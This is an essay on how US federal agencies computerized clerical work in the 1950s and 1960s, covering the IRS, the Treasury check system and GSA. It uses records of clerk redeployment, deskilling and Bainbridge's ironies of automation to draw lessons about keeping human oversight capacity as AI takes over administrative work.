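# What earlier waves of government computerization predict about AI adoption and oversight capacity

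## What overseeing an automated office requires

Government offices have used computers for clerical work since the early 1950s. Over the following decades, tax, pension and benefit agencies computerized their files, and much of the work clerks did by hand now happens without them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is taking on part of what remained, such as reading letters, sorting cases and drafting decisions. If AI takes over administrative work, who will be able to tell when it is wrong? Governments have faced a version of this problem several times, and they kept records of what happened to the clerks, their jobs and their knowledge. Those records cover seventy years, far longer than any study of AI can yet cover, but how well they predict AI's effects depends on how closely the earlier conversions resemble this one.

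The first wave ran from 1951 to the late 1960s, when agencies moved their largest files onto computers and the punched-card machines that fed them, which the US government together called automatic data processing (ADP). *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin (Paschell and Willis, 1958), dates the start to a Census Bureau machine of 1951, three years before any business firm completed an installation. IRS (1992), the federal tax agency's history of itself, has "Computerization" in its heading for 1960 to 1964 and "Processing Nightmares" in its heading for 1980 to 1986. By fiscal 1983 about 27 percent of the agency's 84,000 employees worked in data processing, according to GAO (1983), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, and the IRS was already planning to replace its machines. GAO also reported that thousands of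 jobs were slated for elimination or redesign in another modernization in the 1990s. Electronic filing then grew from 23 million returns in 1997 to 41 million in 2000, while GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) recorded a 16 percent rise in IRS spending on processing. Automated decisions on individual benefit and tax cases characterize the period from about 2005, and generative AI characterizes the period since 2023.

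### A tax office on paper

In fiscal 1954 the IRS received 89 million returns, 67 million of them for income tax. The IRS's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1955) describes how staff handled a return before an auditor looked at it. They first checked, recorded and deposited any payment that came with it. They then sorted, classified and numbered the return (a computer office would call this coding) and made an alphabetical index card with a matching number so that staff could find the return later.

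Next, staff calculated the tax for people who used Form 1040A, which they did more than 11 million times for 1953 incomes. Most taxpayers worked out their own. Staff then posted the results, either recording a balance due and billing it or recording an overpayment and arranging for the Treasury to refund it.

Staff reviewed returns in several layers. They checked taxpayers' arithmetic, either immediately or as part of a later audit. This check covered only the sums, and the notice telling a taxpayer about a correction also warned that an audit might change the figure again. Staff did not check Form 1040A returns this way because the office had done the original arithmetic itself. Other reviews required judgment. The IRS's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue Annual Report* for fiscal 1956 says that district audit divisions closed 286,640 refund claims that year and disallowed 70 percent of the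 $506 million at stake. They allowed two-thirds of the money that individuals claimed but only 22 percent of what corporations claimed, a gap that checking addition would not produce.

A person saw the return at each of these steps. A clerk depositing a check could notice that it did not match the amount on the form, and a clerk making an index card could find that the taxpayer already had one. The work must also have trained people, since someone who computed tax on one form after another learned the rules by applying them and learned the exceptions when a reviewer sent work back.

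Part of what experienced staff knew was never written down. Before the IRS had computers, its most experienced technical people spent thousands of hours going through stacks of returns by hand to choose which ones to audit, as the agency's deputy commissioner Smith recalled in *Automation in Tax Administration*, soon after the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Skill that people can exercise but have not written down, and perhaps could not, is called tacit knowledge. It is one component of institutional expertise, which is everything an organization's staff know about its rules, cases and systems. But Smith, who was promoting the replacement for hand selection, complained that a substantial share of the returns chosen this way had nothing wrong with them, and he blamed the guesswork involved more than the people doing it.

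Not every clerk in a paper office had this knowledge. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist study of work, follows a customer's order through a company office and describes how managers had divided up the bookkeeper's job well before computers. One clerk opened the mail, another cleared credit, and others typed the invoice, added the prices or posted the account. Anything that required interpreting policy went to someone higher up. Braverman says these clerks lost all understanding of the process as a whole. If he is right, by the 1950s an agency handling 89 million returns probably had a minority of staff who knew the tax system and a majority who knew only one step of it, so most clerks had lost their overview before computers could take it away.

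### What the computer took out

By the end of the 1960s the IRS's computers verified the arithmetic on returns, looked for duplicate and missing returns, posted accounts to a master file and chose which returns to audit. To develop a method for choosing them, the agency had auditors examine a special sample of returns, fed the errors they found into a computer, and derived a formula that weighted the features of a return by how well they separated large tax errors from small ones. The computer then scored every return in the country with the same formula. People still received the returns, keyed in the data and carried out the audits, but clerks no longer did the calculating, comparing and noticing in between.

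Automation moved judgment from the middle of the office process to the beginning. Braverman observed that whoever designs the codes for entering data must provide for every case in advance, because nothing is left for a person to recognize and deal with later, and the machine acts on whatever data it receives unless a figure falls outside limits a programmer has set.

The routine results were often better. According to Smith, correcting simple arithmetic in one year yielded $315 million in extra tax and $140 million in refunds that taxpayers had not asked for, which nearly paid for the whole data processing system. GAO reported that 2.8 percent of electronic returns in the 1992 filing season contained errors, compared with 18 percent of paper ones, mainly because software caught mistakes before filing and nobody had to process the returns by hand. People who filed electronically that year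 may have had simpler affairs, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, these figures suggest that clerks were not a reliable filter, since they made errors as well as catching them.

A wrong rule in a program can be harder to notice than a clerk's mistake. Clerks make mistakes one at a time and in various directions, so a colleague may well catch them. The program makes the same mistake on every return the rule applies to, and each result looks as tidy as a correct one.

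An agency's oversight capacity is its supply of people with enough knowledge, time and authority to find and correct an automated system's errors. It has three parts. If a tax program keeps using last year's exemption after Congress has changed it, somebody has to recalculate the tax on a finished bill and see that the bill is wrong. This takes case checking, the ability to judge whether a single decision is right. Somebody also has to find the faulty instruction, know what else depends on it and change it, which takes system knowledge. If a contractor wrote the program, somebody inside the agency has to specify the repair, test the contractor's work and reject it if it fails, which is supplier supervision.

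In the paper office, an experienced supervisor could both check cases and maintain the system, because the system was the office's own procedure. Computers made these separate jobs. Smith remarked, while discussing the confidentiality of tax data, that the people who ran computer equipment were usually machine specialists and not necessarily trained tax officials. If nobody at an agency understands the system, its case checkers will correct the same error bill by bill. Even good programmers may never learn of the error if nobody checks cases.

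### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why such knowledge fades is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which draws on chemical plants and cockpits. It describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

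Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. A takeover usually happens because something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than the old manual job required. Knowledge also depends on use. People readily recall what they use often, and in Bainbridge's view they come to understand how a process behaves only by working with it and getting feedback on whether their actions worked. Classroom teaching without practice has little lasting effect. Most important for the present subject, the first people to monitor an automated plant were its former manual operators, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

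Monitoring is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators who have to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. A computer that applies fully specified rules works faster than a person and considers more factors, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. A human monitor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the largest training budgets, because their operators have the least to do.

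The half-hour limit on attention matters less in an office, since a tax official can pull a file and think about it for a day. The argument about knowledge seems to carry over well, and may be stronger, because officials often get less feedback on their mistakes. A plant operator who turns a valve too far sees the gauge move, but an official who approves a wrong assessment may hear of it only months later, through an appeal that another department handles, or may never hear of it. Later work has kept returning to Bainbridge's point that a monitor needs skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), for example, treats variability in how people work as indispensable, though designers tend to see it as a liability. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps without direction, and contend that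 supervising them wears down the abilities needed to supervise them.

### Deskilling and the reply to it

Bainbridge treated the loss of skill as an accident of design, while Braverman saw it as closer to the purpose. He argued that managers divide work so that a few people plan and the rest carry out simple, low-paid tasks, and that they use the computer to do the same. The result is deskilling, a fall in the skill that a job demands or that its holder keeps. In the 1940s and early 1950s, a punched-card worker ran every machine in a small installation and learned to program them by wiring their panels, much as an apprentice learns a trade. The computer brought separate grades of job, from systems analyst down to key punch operator, who typed data onto cards. Key punching became the largest of the new occupations. It took a week or two to learn and offered little prospect of promotion. In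 one study that Braverman quotes, messengers often rose to file clerk, typist and then secretary, while key punch operators tended to stay where they were.

Many people at the time expected the opposite, that machines would take over the drudgery and leave people with better work. Paschell and Willis wrote that programming called for considerable experience or a college-level education, that many other computer jobs also needed more skill and training than most clerical work, and that a high-school diploma was generally the minimum. Smith made a similar case for the tax agency, where experienced staff who had once sorted returns could now spend their time examining them. Smith's example is a real difficulty for Braverman, because examiners who audit more cases get more practice judging them.

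Sociologists of work have often dismissed Braverman, and a common charge is that he was nostalgic for the artisan's workshop, though Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he answered it in his own introduction. He also retold a story that complicates the assumption that clerks who know more do better work. In revolutionary France, Prony organized the calculation of a vast set of mathematical tables. A handful of mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty people only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they were usually more accurate than those who did. Prony checked the results by having a separate workshop produce the same tables. This could expose mistakes in addition, but only the mathematicians could have found a bad formula that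 both workshops used.

The two camps were partly counting different people. A computer can raise the skill of the few who design the work and lower it for the many who enter the data, so the average change in skill is a poor guide to oversight. It matters more whether people move between the two groups. Braverman reported that people entered the upper grades directly, without all-around training in the lower ones. If government agencies recruited that way, their programmers would never have handled a case. If they trained their own clerks to program, then for one generation at least, the same people would have known how to check cases and how the system worked.

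### Predictions that the record can test

Displacement here means the loss of a person's existing work to a machine, whether or not that person stays employed. An agency can redeploy displaced clerks, moving them to other jobs and usually retraining them, or it can shrink by attrition, leaving posts empty when people resign or retire. The choice matters for oversight as well as for the clerks, because redeployed clerks are still there to explain how a rule works.

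Agencies will probably dismiss few clerks at first. An agency cannot stop collecting taxes while it converts its files, so for a time it needs both the old clerks and the new machine staff. Ordinary resignations will later remove many posts without anybody being fired. Rising workloads also make dismissals less likely. According to Paschell and Willis's figures, clerical workers grew from 1 in 20 American workers in 1910 to about 1 in 7 by 1958, despite decades of office machinery. Dismissal of a large share of the displaced clerks within the first few years would be evidence against this prediction. An example from business in Braverman's book suggests the prediction could fail. One bank went from 600 bookkeepers to 150 within eighteen months of installing electronic bookkeeping machines, with a data-processing staff of 122, although we cannot tell from those numbers alone how many people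 lost their jobs.

The loss of knowledge should come late. If 5 percent of the clerks who learned the work by hand leave each year, 60 percent are still there after ten years and 36 percent after twenty. If Bainbridge is right, those who stay will also lose skill through disuse, so knowledge should decline somewhat faster than staff leave. An agency would look healthy for a decade or more, then find that it depended on a few veterans or a contractor to explain its own results. Two findings would count against this idea. If oversight collapsed at conversion, while the trained staff were still there, that would point to bad design or to disuse alone. The idea would also be weakened if the trained staff left and their successors found and fixed errors just as well, either because the agency had taught them or because the old knowledge was no longer useful. Tax law and caseloads also changed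 over those decades and could have affected oversight, so a decline at the predicted time is only weak support.

An agency should lose knowledge faster if it cuts staff before the new system works. Most of a new program's faults are still undiscovered, and the people best able to find them are those who can do the same calculation by hand and compare the results. An agency that lets them go early should see more errors reach the public, take longer to correct them, and perhaps have to hire people back. The prediction fails if agencies that cut early repaired their systems as quickly as those that waited. Comparisons between agencies can mislead, because one that is short of money may both cut staff early and buy a poor system. The order of events within a single agency is better evidence, especially where managers cut staff in some offices but kept others using the same program fully staffed.

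## What happened to clerks when US agencies bought computers, 1954 to 1967

In the late 1950s many federal officials expected computers to put thousands of clerks out of work almost overnight. O. Glenn Stahl of the Civil Service Commission, which set the rules for federal hiring, recalled in October 1962 that people had imagined a machine arriving one day and hundreds of employees leaving about a month later. He told a House subcommittee that this had not happened, because converting an office took so long. The subcommittee had asked civilian agencies to report on their computers and the people whose work the computers took over. Their answers, printed in the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Use of Electronic Data Processing Equipment* (1962), are detailed enough to test whether agencies dismissed few clerks at first.

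The government had 524 computers in mid-1960 and about 1,006 two years later. At the end of fiscal 1961, the Defense Department employed 74 percent of the people who ran and programmed them. But the subcommittee left Defense and the atomic energy and space agencies for separate hearings because they had so many computers. The 1962 record therefore covers civilian offices, especially the Treasury's, and clerks at military sites such as supply depots may have fared better or worse.

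### Paying the government's checks

The best-documented case is the Treasury's system for paying government checks. In the mid-1950s, the Office of the Treasurer and the Federal Reserve banks paid the checks and dealt with claims about them. GAO then reconciled the checks as part of its audit by comparing those paid with the records of those agencies had issued. In October 1955 officials decided to move payment and reconciliation to a single computer system under the Treasurer. The old arrangement employed 1,567 people in fiscal 1956, its last full year. The new one employed 818 in fiscal 1959 and handled 14 percent more checks.

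The planning committee had recommended that the 753 Treasury and GAO employees doing the work get first claim on jobs in the new system, and that both agencies consider the rest for any other job they could fill. The Treasurer began telling employees about the plans in October 1955, well before the conversion started. In August 1959, Edward Mahoney of GAO and George Stickney of the Treasury reported what had happened to all 753, plus two who had joined since. The table compares their count with the Treasury's later count for all its bureaus, which should include the Treasurer's share of the check staff.

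| What became of the staff | Check project, 1956 to 1959 | All Treasury bureaus, July 1956 to June 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in the new computer operation | 190 (25%) | about 30% |
| Moved to other jobs | 368 (49%) | about 46% |
| Resigned, retired, died or left the rolls | 112 (15%) | about 14% |
| Lost their jobs involuntarily | none by formal layoff | about 10% |
| Stayed to finish old work or do unrelated work | 85 (11%) | not listed |
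| Total | 755 | 3,000 to 3,500 |

Neither agency had to use the government's formal layoff procedure, which tends to unsettle many more people than it removes because senior staff can claim the posts of junior ones. Mahoney and Stickney considered this the project's most important result. But their count leaves out the Federal Reserve banks, which cut the staff doing this work from 565 to 234. Those 331 posts were 44 percent of the total reduction, and nobody told the subcommittee what happened to the people who held them.

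The Treasurer's Office, which ran the computer, spent about $368,000 a year more than it would have under the old system, mainly on renting equipment. The savings came from GAO and the banks and amounted to $2.9 million a year for the government overall, so most of the clerical work disappeared outside the Treasurer's Office.

Computerization also changed how GAO oversaw government checks. GAO had 384 people on reconciliation in 1956 and expected to keep 15 of them, who handled unrelated accounts. Until then, one agency had paid the checks and GAO had independently matched them against the records. Afterward the Treasurer's computer did both, and GAO audited the results and the system's internal controls. The matching itself probably improved. Once disbursing offices sent their records on magnetic tape, the Treasury expected the computer to catch any difference between the amount issued and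 the amount paid within days of a check's arrival. But GAO no longer had hundreds of people examining individual checks. Its auditors now relied on the computer's controls, so they needed to understand how those controls worked.

### The Treasury's six-year count

The Treasury had 35 computers by 1962. Between July 1956 and June 1962 it assigned 3,000 to 3,500 employees, fewer than 5 percent of its civilian staff, to operations that computers affected. It hired 1,200 other people for computer work and estimated a net loss of about 1,000 positions.

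That figure follows from the others. If 3,000 people did the old work, 30 percent of them, or 900, moved to the computer operation. Adding the 1,200 new hires gives 2,100 new jobs in place of 3,000 old ones, a loss of 900. Starting from 3,500 people gives a loss of 1,250. The calculation assumes that every affected job disappeared, which the Treasury did not say, but the Treasury's estimate falls between these two results.

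The same percentages mean that 300 to 350 people lost their jobs involuntarily, though it is hard to tell in which bureaus. The Treasurer's Office avoided layoffs, the IRS reported none from its new pilot operation, and the Bureau of Accounts, which issued most civilian agencies' checks, said it had used layoff procedures only for employees who did not want to go on working. The Bureau of the Public Debt referred the subcommittee to a statement it had submitted in 1960 about its original conversion, so some of the dismissals may have happened there. The department's total looks worse than the accounts its bureaus chose to give in detail. Still, one displaced employee in ten is a small share, and it supports the expectation that agencies would move most clerks elsewhere.

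The Treasury had about 1,000 fewer positions, even though 1,200 people came in from outside the affected offices and only 720 to 840 of the affected employees left through attrition or dismissal. This was possible because roughly 1,400 to 1,600 displaced clerks took other jobs, many of which would otherwise have gone to new recruits. Much of the loss probably fell on people the government never hired, and no agency counted them as displaced staff.

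### Veterans' checks move to Chicago

Clerks could also lose their work because another agency had bought a computer. In May 1958 the Veterans' Administration told the Treasury that it would computerize its benefit accounts and centralize them in Chicago from January 1960. The Treasury's Bureau of Accounts, which issued about 60 million checks a year to veterans and their dependents from offices around the country, concluded that it would have to issue them from Chicago too. Veterans' payments made up more than half the work of its offices in Cleveland, Los Angeles, St. Louis, Atlanta, Richmond and Minneapolis, and the Treasury closed all six between February and July 1960. The Salt Lake City office closed in June 1962, and the New York office prepared to lose more than half of its staff as social security and tax refund payments also moved to computers.

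By the end of 1962 the bureau expected to have removed about 457 jobs and added about 225 in the offices that received the work, for a net loss of 232. It had found places for 16 of the 17 people left in Salt Lake City and for all but two of New York's surplus staff. Like the Treasurer's Office, it stopped permanent hiring, filled gaps with temporary staff and asked other agencies and private employers to take people. It also added a national placement service.

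The bureau announced the first six closures in May 1959, ten to thirteen months before the offices shut. Its chief disbursing officer acknowledged that early notice would make it harder to keep the work going, but wrote that "the welfare of our employees is paramount." Qualified employees did leave as soon as jobs came up, while the old work still had to be done, and some functions were left with a minimum of qualified staff supported by temporary workers. The bureau said that service did not suffer, but an office handling more difficult cases than routine monthly payments might not have managed so well.

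### The IRS master file

The largest civilian conversion was only beginning in 1962. The IRS still processed most returns and did most of its accounting in 62 districts, with some help from card-fed computers in three service centers. Under its master file plan, every taxpayer would have one account with a permanent number, stored on magnetic tape at a national computer center in Martinsburg, West Virginia. Nine regional service centers would prepare the file's input and process its output. The agency could then compare all of a taxpayer's transactions before sending a bill or refund, which was difficult when the records were kept in different places.

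The Treasury approved the plan in March 1959. The IRS chose its equipment in July 1960, opened the pilot center in Atlanta in January 1961 and expected to finish the whole conversion by 1967. The plan affected work done by about 12,000 permanent district employees. It would move roughly half of that work out of the districts and eliminate about 6,000 of their positions. On average, each district would lose 10 percent of the work in the first year, 15 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third.

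The nine centers were to have about 8,000 permanent staff, 2,000 more than the number of district positions due to disappear. The real increase is uncertain because some of the new jobs may have replaced jobs in the three older centers, but Mahoney thought the new system would probably need more people than the old one. The problem for clerks was that the work was moving from 62 districts to nine centers, and a vacancy in another city did not help those who could not relocate.

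The IRS decided early to try to avoid both layoffs and forced transfers beyond commuting distance. It began planning for this in 1960, one month after inviting manufacturers to bid. At each stage, managers identified which employees would lose their work and planned how to place each one before the work went away. They kept an inventory of these employees' skills and compared it with every vacancy in the agency. They put temporary staff into jobs that would later disappear or that a displaced clerk would later need, and staffed the new centers from the affected districts where they could.

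The Civil Service Commission relaxed its rules for the IRS. The IRS could give capable employees jobs they were not formally qualified for, if training would make up the difference. It could also lend staff to other units for longer than the usual six months, bring back former employees temporarily and give temporary promotions. When it had to recruit, it could select people qualified for both the existing job and one that would exist after the conversion. Some employees whose jobs it abolished could retire early.

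The IRS trained employees in three phases. They first learned skills that might make them eligible for other jobs, before anyone knew which jobs they would get. They received specific training after they moved, and further training was available for people who proved very difficult to place. The agency also appointed a redeployment officer in each region and district, interviewed affected employees individually and produced a monthly newsletter and a film called *ADP and You*. Its plan included the advance planning, retraining, reassignment and definite placement programs that employee organizations had asked the subcommittee for in March 1960.

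### Halfway through in Atlanta

The Atlanta region's districts had to eliminate 530 permanent positions. By June 1962, eighteen months after the center opened, they had eliminated about 260 without a dismissal or an involuntary transfer. The region had placed 206 employees from the affected work in the new center or in other continuing jobs. If all 206 had held positions that were among the 260, resignations, retirements and similar departures account for the remaining 50 or so.

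This was a good result, but it covered only half the reduction, and probably the easier half. Employees with the most marketable skills and those happy to change jobs would tend to go first. The remaining clerks would compete for vacancies that their colleagues had been filling for a year and a half. The plan allowed for this with a training phase for people whom nobody could place.

The districts also seem to have lost permanent staff faster than work. On the average schedule, a district halfway through its second year would have transferred about 17.5 percent of its work, roughly a third of the eventual total. By then, Atlanta's districts had cut half of the positions they were due to cut. If Atlanta followed that schedule, temporary workers and the remaining permanent staff must have covered the difference. The IRS intended something like this, because it wanted to place people before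 their work disappeared. This protected employees, but it temporarily left old procedures to people with less experience of them, just as a new system was starting up.

Atlanta was also an unusually favorable case. It was the pilot, national officials watched it closely, and the Labor Department chose the IRS for a long-term study partly because of the agency's intensive planning. *Impact of office automation in the Internal Revenue Service* (Riche and Alliston, 1963) reported the department's research on the first stages of the changeover. It was published in July 1963, six months after the second region was due to start and four years before the IRS expected to finish, so it could not establish whether the agency kept its promise to the other regions. The half-completed Atlanta reduction is evidence that a careful agency could redeploy several hundred clerks, but it does not show how 6,000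 fared.

### Why there were so few dismissals

Growing workloads did much to protect clerks' jobs. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies and runs buildings for other agencies, processed 1.3 million bills, claims and inventory documents in 1955 with 534 staff-years. In 1962 it processed 2.9 million with 313. That was a reduction of 221 staff-years, but at the 1955 rate the 1962 workload would have taken about 1,190. Machines and the accompanying changes in method therefore saved nearly 880 staff-years, about three-quarters of them in jobs that GSA never had to create. If the workload had stayed flat, the same improvement in productivity would have left GSA needing only about 140 of the original 534 staff-years.

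Some of GSA's growth came from other parts of the government. The military services were increasingly ordering common supplies from GSA instead of stocking their own. When Representative August Johansen asked what the services had been able to close as a result, GSA's witness did not know of anything. If military clerks lost work because of the change, those losses should be counted against GSA's gains, but the hearings had excluded the Defense Department.

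Spreading the reductions over several years also helped. If one clerk in five leaves each year and the agency does not permanently replace them, nearly half of the positions are empty after three years. The IRS had scheduled a 50 percent reduction over that period. In practice, only about 14 percent of the affected clerks left, by the Treasury's count, and most of the others moved to different jobs. But those jobs were open largely because other people had resigned or retired, or because an office was growing. An agency can place displaced clerks only as fast as suitable jobs come up. The Treasury had some 500 to 580 affected people a year in a department of more than 84,000, well under 1 percent. If a tenth of the staff had lost their work in the same year, it would have been hard to place them all, even with a generous program.

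Temporary workers made the adjustment easier for permanent ones. Stahl explained that agencies replaced departing permanent clerks with people they could let go much more readily when the machines took over. The Commission had allowed such appointments to last more than a year. State unemployment insurance agencies, the earliest of which had used computers since 1954, did the same. They generally avoided layoffs "except temporaries," and one large agency eliminated 200 jobs that way. A temporary employee who leaves at the end of a conversion has also lost work to a machine, even if he or she knew from the start that the job would end, so agencies that counted only permanent staff understated displacement.

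The agencies were also reporting on their own conduct to a subcommittee that wanted to hear about savings without hardship. Mahoney had helped plan and install the check system whose results he praised, and by 1962 he was a special assistant to the subcommittee. A table accounting for 755 people would have been hard to invent, so the basic numbers are probably sound. The categories are less informative, because "placed in another job" could mean a promotion, a pay cut or a post the person disliked and left within a year, and the Treasury's six-year percentages do not distinguish between these outcomes.

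Johansen had the opposite worry, that computers were not saving enough labor. He objected to the Commission's statement that they only "occasionally" reduced an agency's total staff, and asked how the government could justify buying them. Stahl answered that the word referred to layoffs and that automation often prevented staff growth. The Commission did not regularly collect government-wide information on how computers affected personnel. When it surveyed selected agencies, they reported both increases and decreases in staff for fiscal 1962. The Commission concluded that it could not attribute these changes to computers alone, because the agencies' missions and functions had also changed.

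This limits what anyone can conclude about how many jobs computers eliminated. The evidence that agencies dismissed few permanent employees is stronger, because it is based on what happened to identifiable people. That evidence comes from changes that reached a small part of the workforce at a time and usually took years, in offices where the workload was growing.

### Where the experienced clerks went

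Redeployment kept most displaced clerks in government, but most did not join the computer operations that replaced their old work. About a quarter of the people in the check project joined the new operation, as did 30 percent of those in the Treasury's wider count. These clerks could compare the computer's output with what they remembered doing by hand. Of the 368 check employees who moved to other work, 244 stayed with the Treasurer's Office or GAO, where former colleagues could still ask them questions. The other 124 moved to other Treasury bureaus or other agencies.

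Treasury officials valued this experience and said they wanted displaced staff to keep using their knowledge within the department. None of the counts shows whether anyone later consulted these staff. A check clerk who moved to a payroll office would have practiced payroll work instead. When the House committee's witnesses argued for redeployment, they did not raise the problem that unused skills fade, which Bainbridge described two decades later.

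The agencies kept people and machines in place while they checked whether a new system worked. GAO still had 70 people completing the old reconciliation in mid-1959, after the first full year of the new one. When the Treasurer's Office replaced its original computer in 1962, it paid for both machines to run side by side for at least three weeks so that staff could test the new programs on real files. The office said afterward that a less cautious plan could have led to "rather serious difficulties."

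## Skills lost and skills created in the first US computer offices

About three in ten of the Treasury employees whose work was computerized joined the new computer operations. Some of the jobs there took a week or two to learn, while others required understanding an office procedure well enough to write it out for a machine. Whether an agency still understood its own system depended largely on who got the jobs of designing and programming it.

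If an agency wanted a computer to match its paid checks against its records, a systems analyst would study the existing procedure, judge whether it was worth automating and plan the new procedure. A programmer would turn the plan into detailed instructions for the machine. Key punch operators would punch the figures from paper documents onto cards, and machine operators would load the cards and tapes, run the programs and print the results.

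Stahl of the Civil Service Commission said several of these occupations had practically no predecessors. The table gives the Commission's count of federal staff in them, taken from the hearings of the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service. The grades are from the General Schedule, the federal pay scale for office staff, which ran from 1 to 18.

| Occupation | Fiscal 1958 | Fiscal 1961 | Median grade, 1961 |
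|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems administrator | 326 | 629 | 12 |
| Systems analyst | 0 | 1,663 | 12 |
| Programmer | 1,702 | 3,282 | 9 |
| Computer operator | 725 | 2,045 | 7 |
| Operator of printers and similar equipment | 226 | 636 | 4 |
| Total | 2,979 | 8,255 | |

The total rose by 177 percent in three years. Some of the growth in systems analysts may be relabeling, since agencies reported none in 1958 and the Commission still had no classification standard for the job in 1962. The count also leaves out key punch operators, the largest computer-related occupation in at least one big department, so it gives the impression of a growing profession with only a few junior machine tenders.

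### The Treasury's grades

That department was the Treasury, which had 2,938 permanent employees in automatic data processing in fiscal 1962. Only 484 of them worked in the five occupations in the table. Key punch operators and their immediate supervisors made up about 40 percent of the staff, and people who ran or supervised computers and punched-card machines made up 22 percent. Another 13 percent were analysts, and the Treasury counted programmers as analysts. The rest were managers, other supervisors, technical staff and general clerks. About 65 percent of the staff were in the four lowest grades, 21 percent in grades 5 to 10, and 13 percent in grade 11 or above.

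The Treasury also employed 1,000 to 2,000 temporary key punch operators, all in grades 2 and 3. Including them raises the share of the workforce in key punching to between 55 and 64 percent, and the share in the four lowest grades to between 74 and 79 percent. The analysts' share falls to 10 percent or less.

This looks much like Braverman's picture of a few people planning the work and many entering data. But it cannot establish deskilling, which is a change over time, because the Treasury described only a single year. According to Stahl, the jobs that disappeared were usually in the lower grades, since the machines took over routine work. Low-grade key punching may therefore have replaced equally low-grade clerical work, such as sorting and matching paper checks, with little change in the average grade. A quarter of the Treasury's staff also worked in punched-card units unconnected with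 its computers, so their grades are poor evidence of the computers' effects. Grades are also only a rough guide to what workers knew, because they record how the government classified and paid for jobs.

Apart from key punching, the Treasury filled nearly 90 percent of its data processing jobs from within. Key punch operators left more often, which the Treasury attributed to the work being relatively unskilled, and how easily it could replace them depended on the local economy. The people who typed in the documents were therefore often newcomers who had little time to learn the rules behind them.

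### Turning staff into programmers

Agencies had little choice but to train their own experts. The Commission reported that federal pay and a shortage of qualified people made it nearly impossible to hire trained programmers and analysts from outside the government. The selected agencies it surveyed filled 576 computer vacancies in fiscal 1962, 82 percent of them with their own employees, 8 percent from other federal agencies and 10 percent from outside the government. Of the 282 programmers, 234 came from inside the agency.

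The Treasury's Bureau of Accounts gave an aptitude test to more than 700 of its employees to find candidates. Across the Treasury, about 500 people took intensive courses of one to ten weeks that year in systems work, programming or operating equipment. The agencies in the Commission's survey taught 688 employees in 33 classes of their own and sent 705 to courses run by manufacturers, universities and others. The Commission let agencies count training in place of the experience a job normally required and promote people faster once they had completed it.

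A person could learn enough to start programming in a few weeks, but learning how an agency worked took much longer. Written procedures seldom cover every case a program must handle. Suppose clerks had always held a payment for a day if a change of address arrived with it, although no manual told them to. A programmer who had worked in that office would probably include this step, but an outsider following the manual could leave it out.

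The former insider would also be more likely to recognize a wrong result and know which colleague could explain it. Such a person could check cases and repair the program. The Commission saw this advantage when it changed its computer in 1962. It trained existing staff, which avoided recruiting problems and gave it technical employees who already knew its operations.

### Which insiders got the jobs

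The Commission's survey did not record where in an agency the new programmers had previously worked. A programmer from the budget office counted as an internal appointment even if he had never handled a benefit claim. Evidence on this point has to come from private business.

*Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) reports a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 private offices. Between 1954 and 1956, each had installed a large computer of a type that cost more than $1 million to buy or $25,000 a month to rent. In 18 of the offices, the researchers used personnel records to follow 2,815 people whose units lost work to the computer, from six months before installation to one year after.

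Many of Weinberg's findings agree with the federal agencies' account. Employers laid off only nine of these people during the 18 months. The 20 offices filled more than 80 percent of 915 new computer jobs with their own employees. One insurance company said it did this partly so that its programmers would understand life insurance and the company's procedures. Another office gave more weight to experience with the company than to test results.

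But the companies seldom recruited the clerks who had done the work by hand. Only 52 of the 915 came from the units whose work had gone onto the computer, while nearly 700 others came from elsewhere in the same companies. Among the programmers and planners, 44 percent had done accounting or other professional work, 12 percent had been administrators or supervisors, and only 9 percent had posted, checked or filed records.

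This weakens the argument that internal recruitment preserved knowledge of individual cases, though it may have preserved knowledge of the whole system well. An accountant who had designed procedures could know more about how the parts of the office worked together than a clerk who had spent years on one step, but the clerk was more likely to know about the unusual cases that came through that step. Ideally, an office would have put both on the project.

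The Treasury moved 30 percent of its affected employees into computer operations, compared with less than 2 percent at Weinberg's companies, but the two figures measure different things. Weinberg counted programming, planning, computer operation and their management, and excluded key punching. The Treasury's figure covers its data processing operations generally. By the Treasury's percentages, some 900 to 1,050 affected employees had moved into those operations by mid-1962, when only 484 people held jobs in the Commission's five computer occupations. Even if affected employees had filled all 484 jobs, roughly half of those who moved would have been doing something else, such as key punching, punched-card work or ordinary clerical work. This assumes that most of them were still there in 1962, but only very high turnover would change the conclusion much.

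### Who was left out

The private companies also favored younger men with more schooling for computer jobs. Women made up 53 percent of the staff in the affected units but held 11 percent of the computer jobs. Company officials cited women's higher turnover and the need for operators to work late shifts. College graduates held 42 percent of the computer jobs, compared with about 7 percent of the jobs in the affected units.

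Age mattered most for the transfer of knowledge. Only six of the 644 employees aged 45 or over in the affected units moved to the computer staff. Many personnel officials thought older people learned more slowly and adapted less easily, and some qualified older employees were reluctant to apply. Weinberg pointed out that older employees had done well in the few cases where companies chose them, and that research had found wide differences in learning ability at every age. By treating age as a sign of inflexibility, companies passed over many of the employees who had worked longest with the procedures the computer staff would program.

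Programmers could still ask experienced staff for help, but not everyone wanted to give it. One insurance company kept its experienced supervisors, but those who felt that the computer had lowered their standing were reluctant to tell the new unit about their procedures. As a result, the programmers had trouble learning what the supervisors knew.

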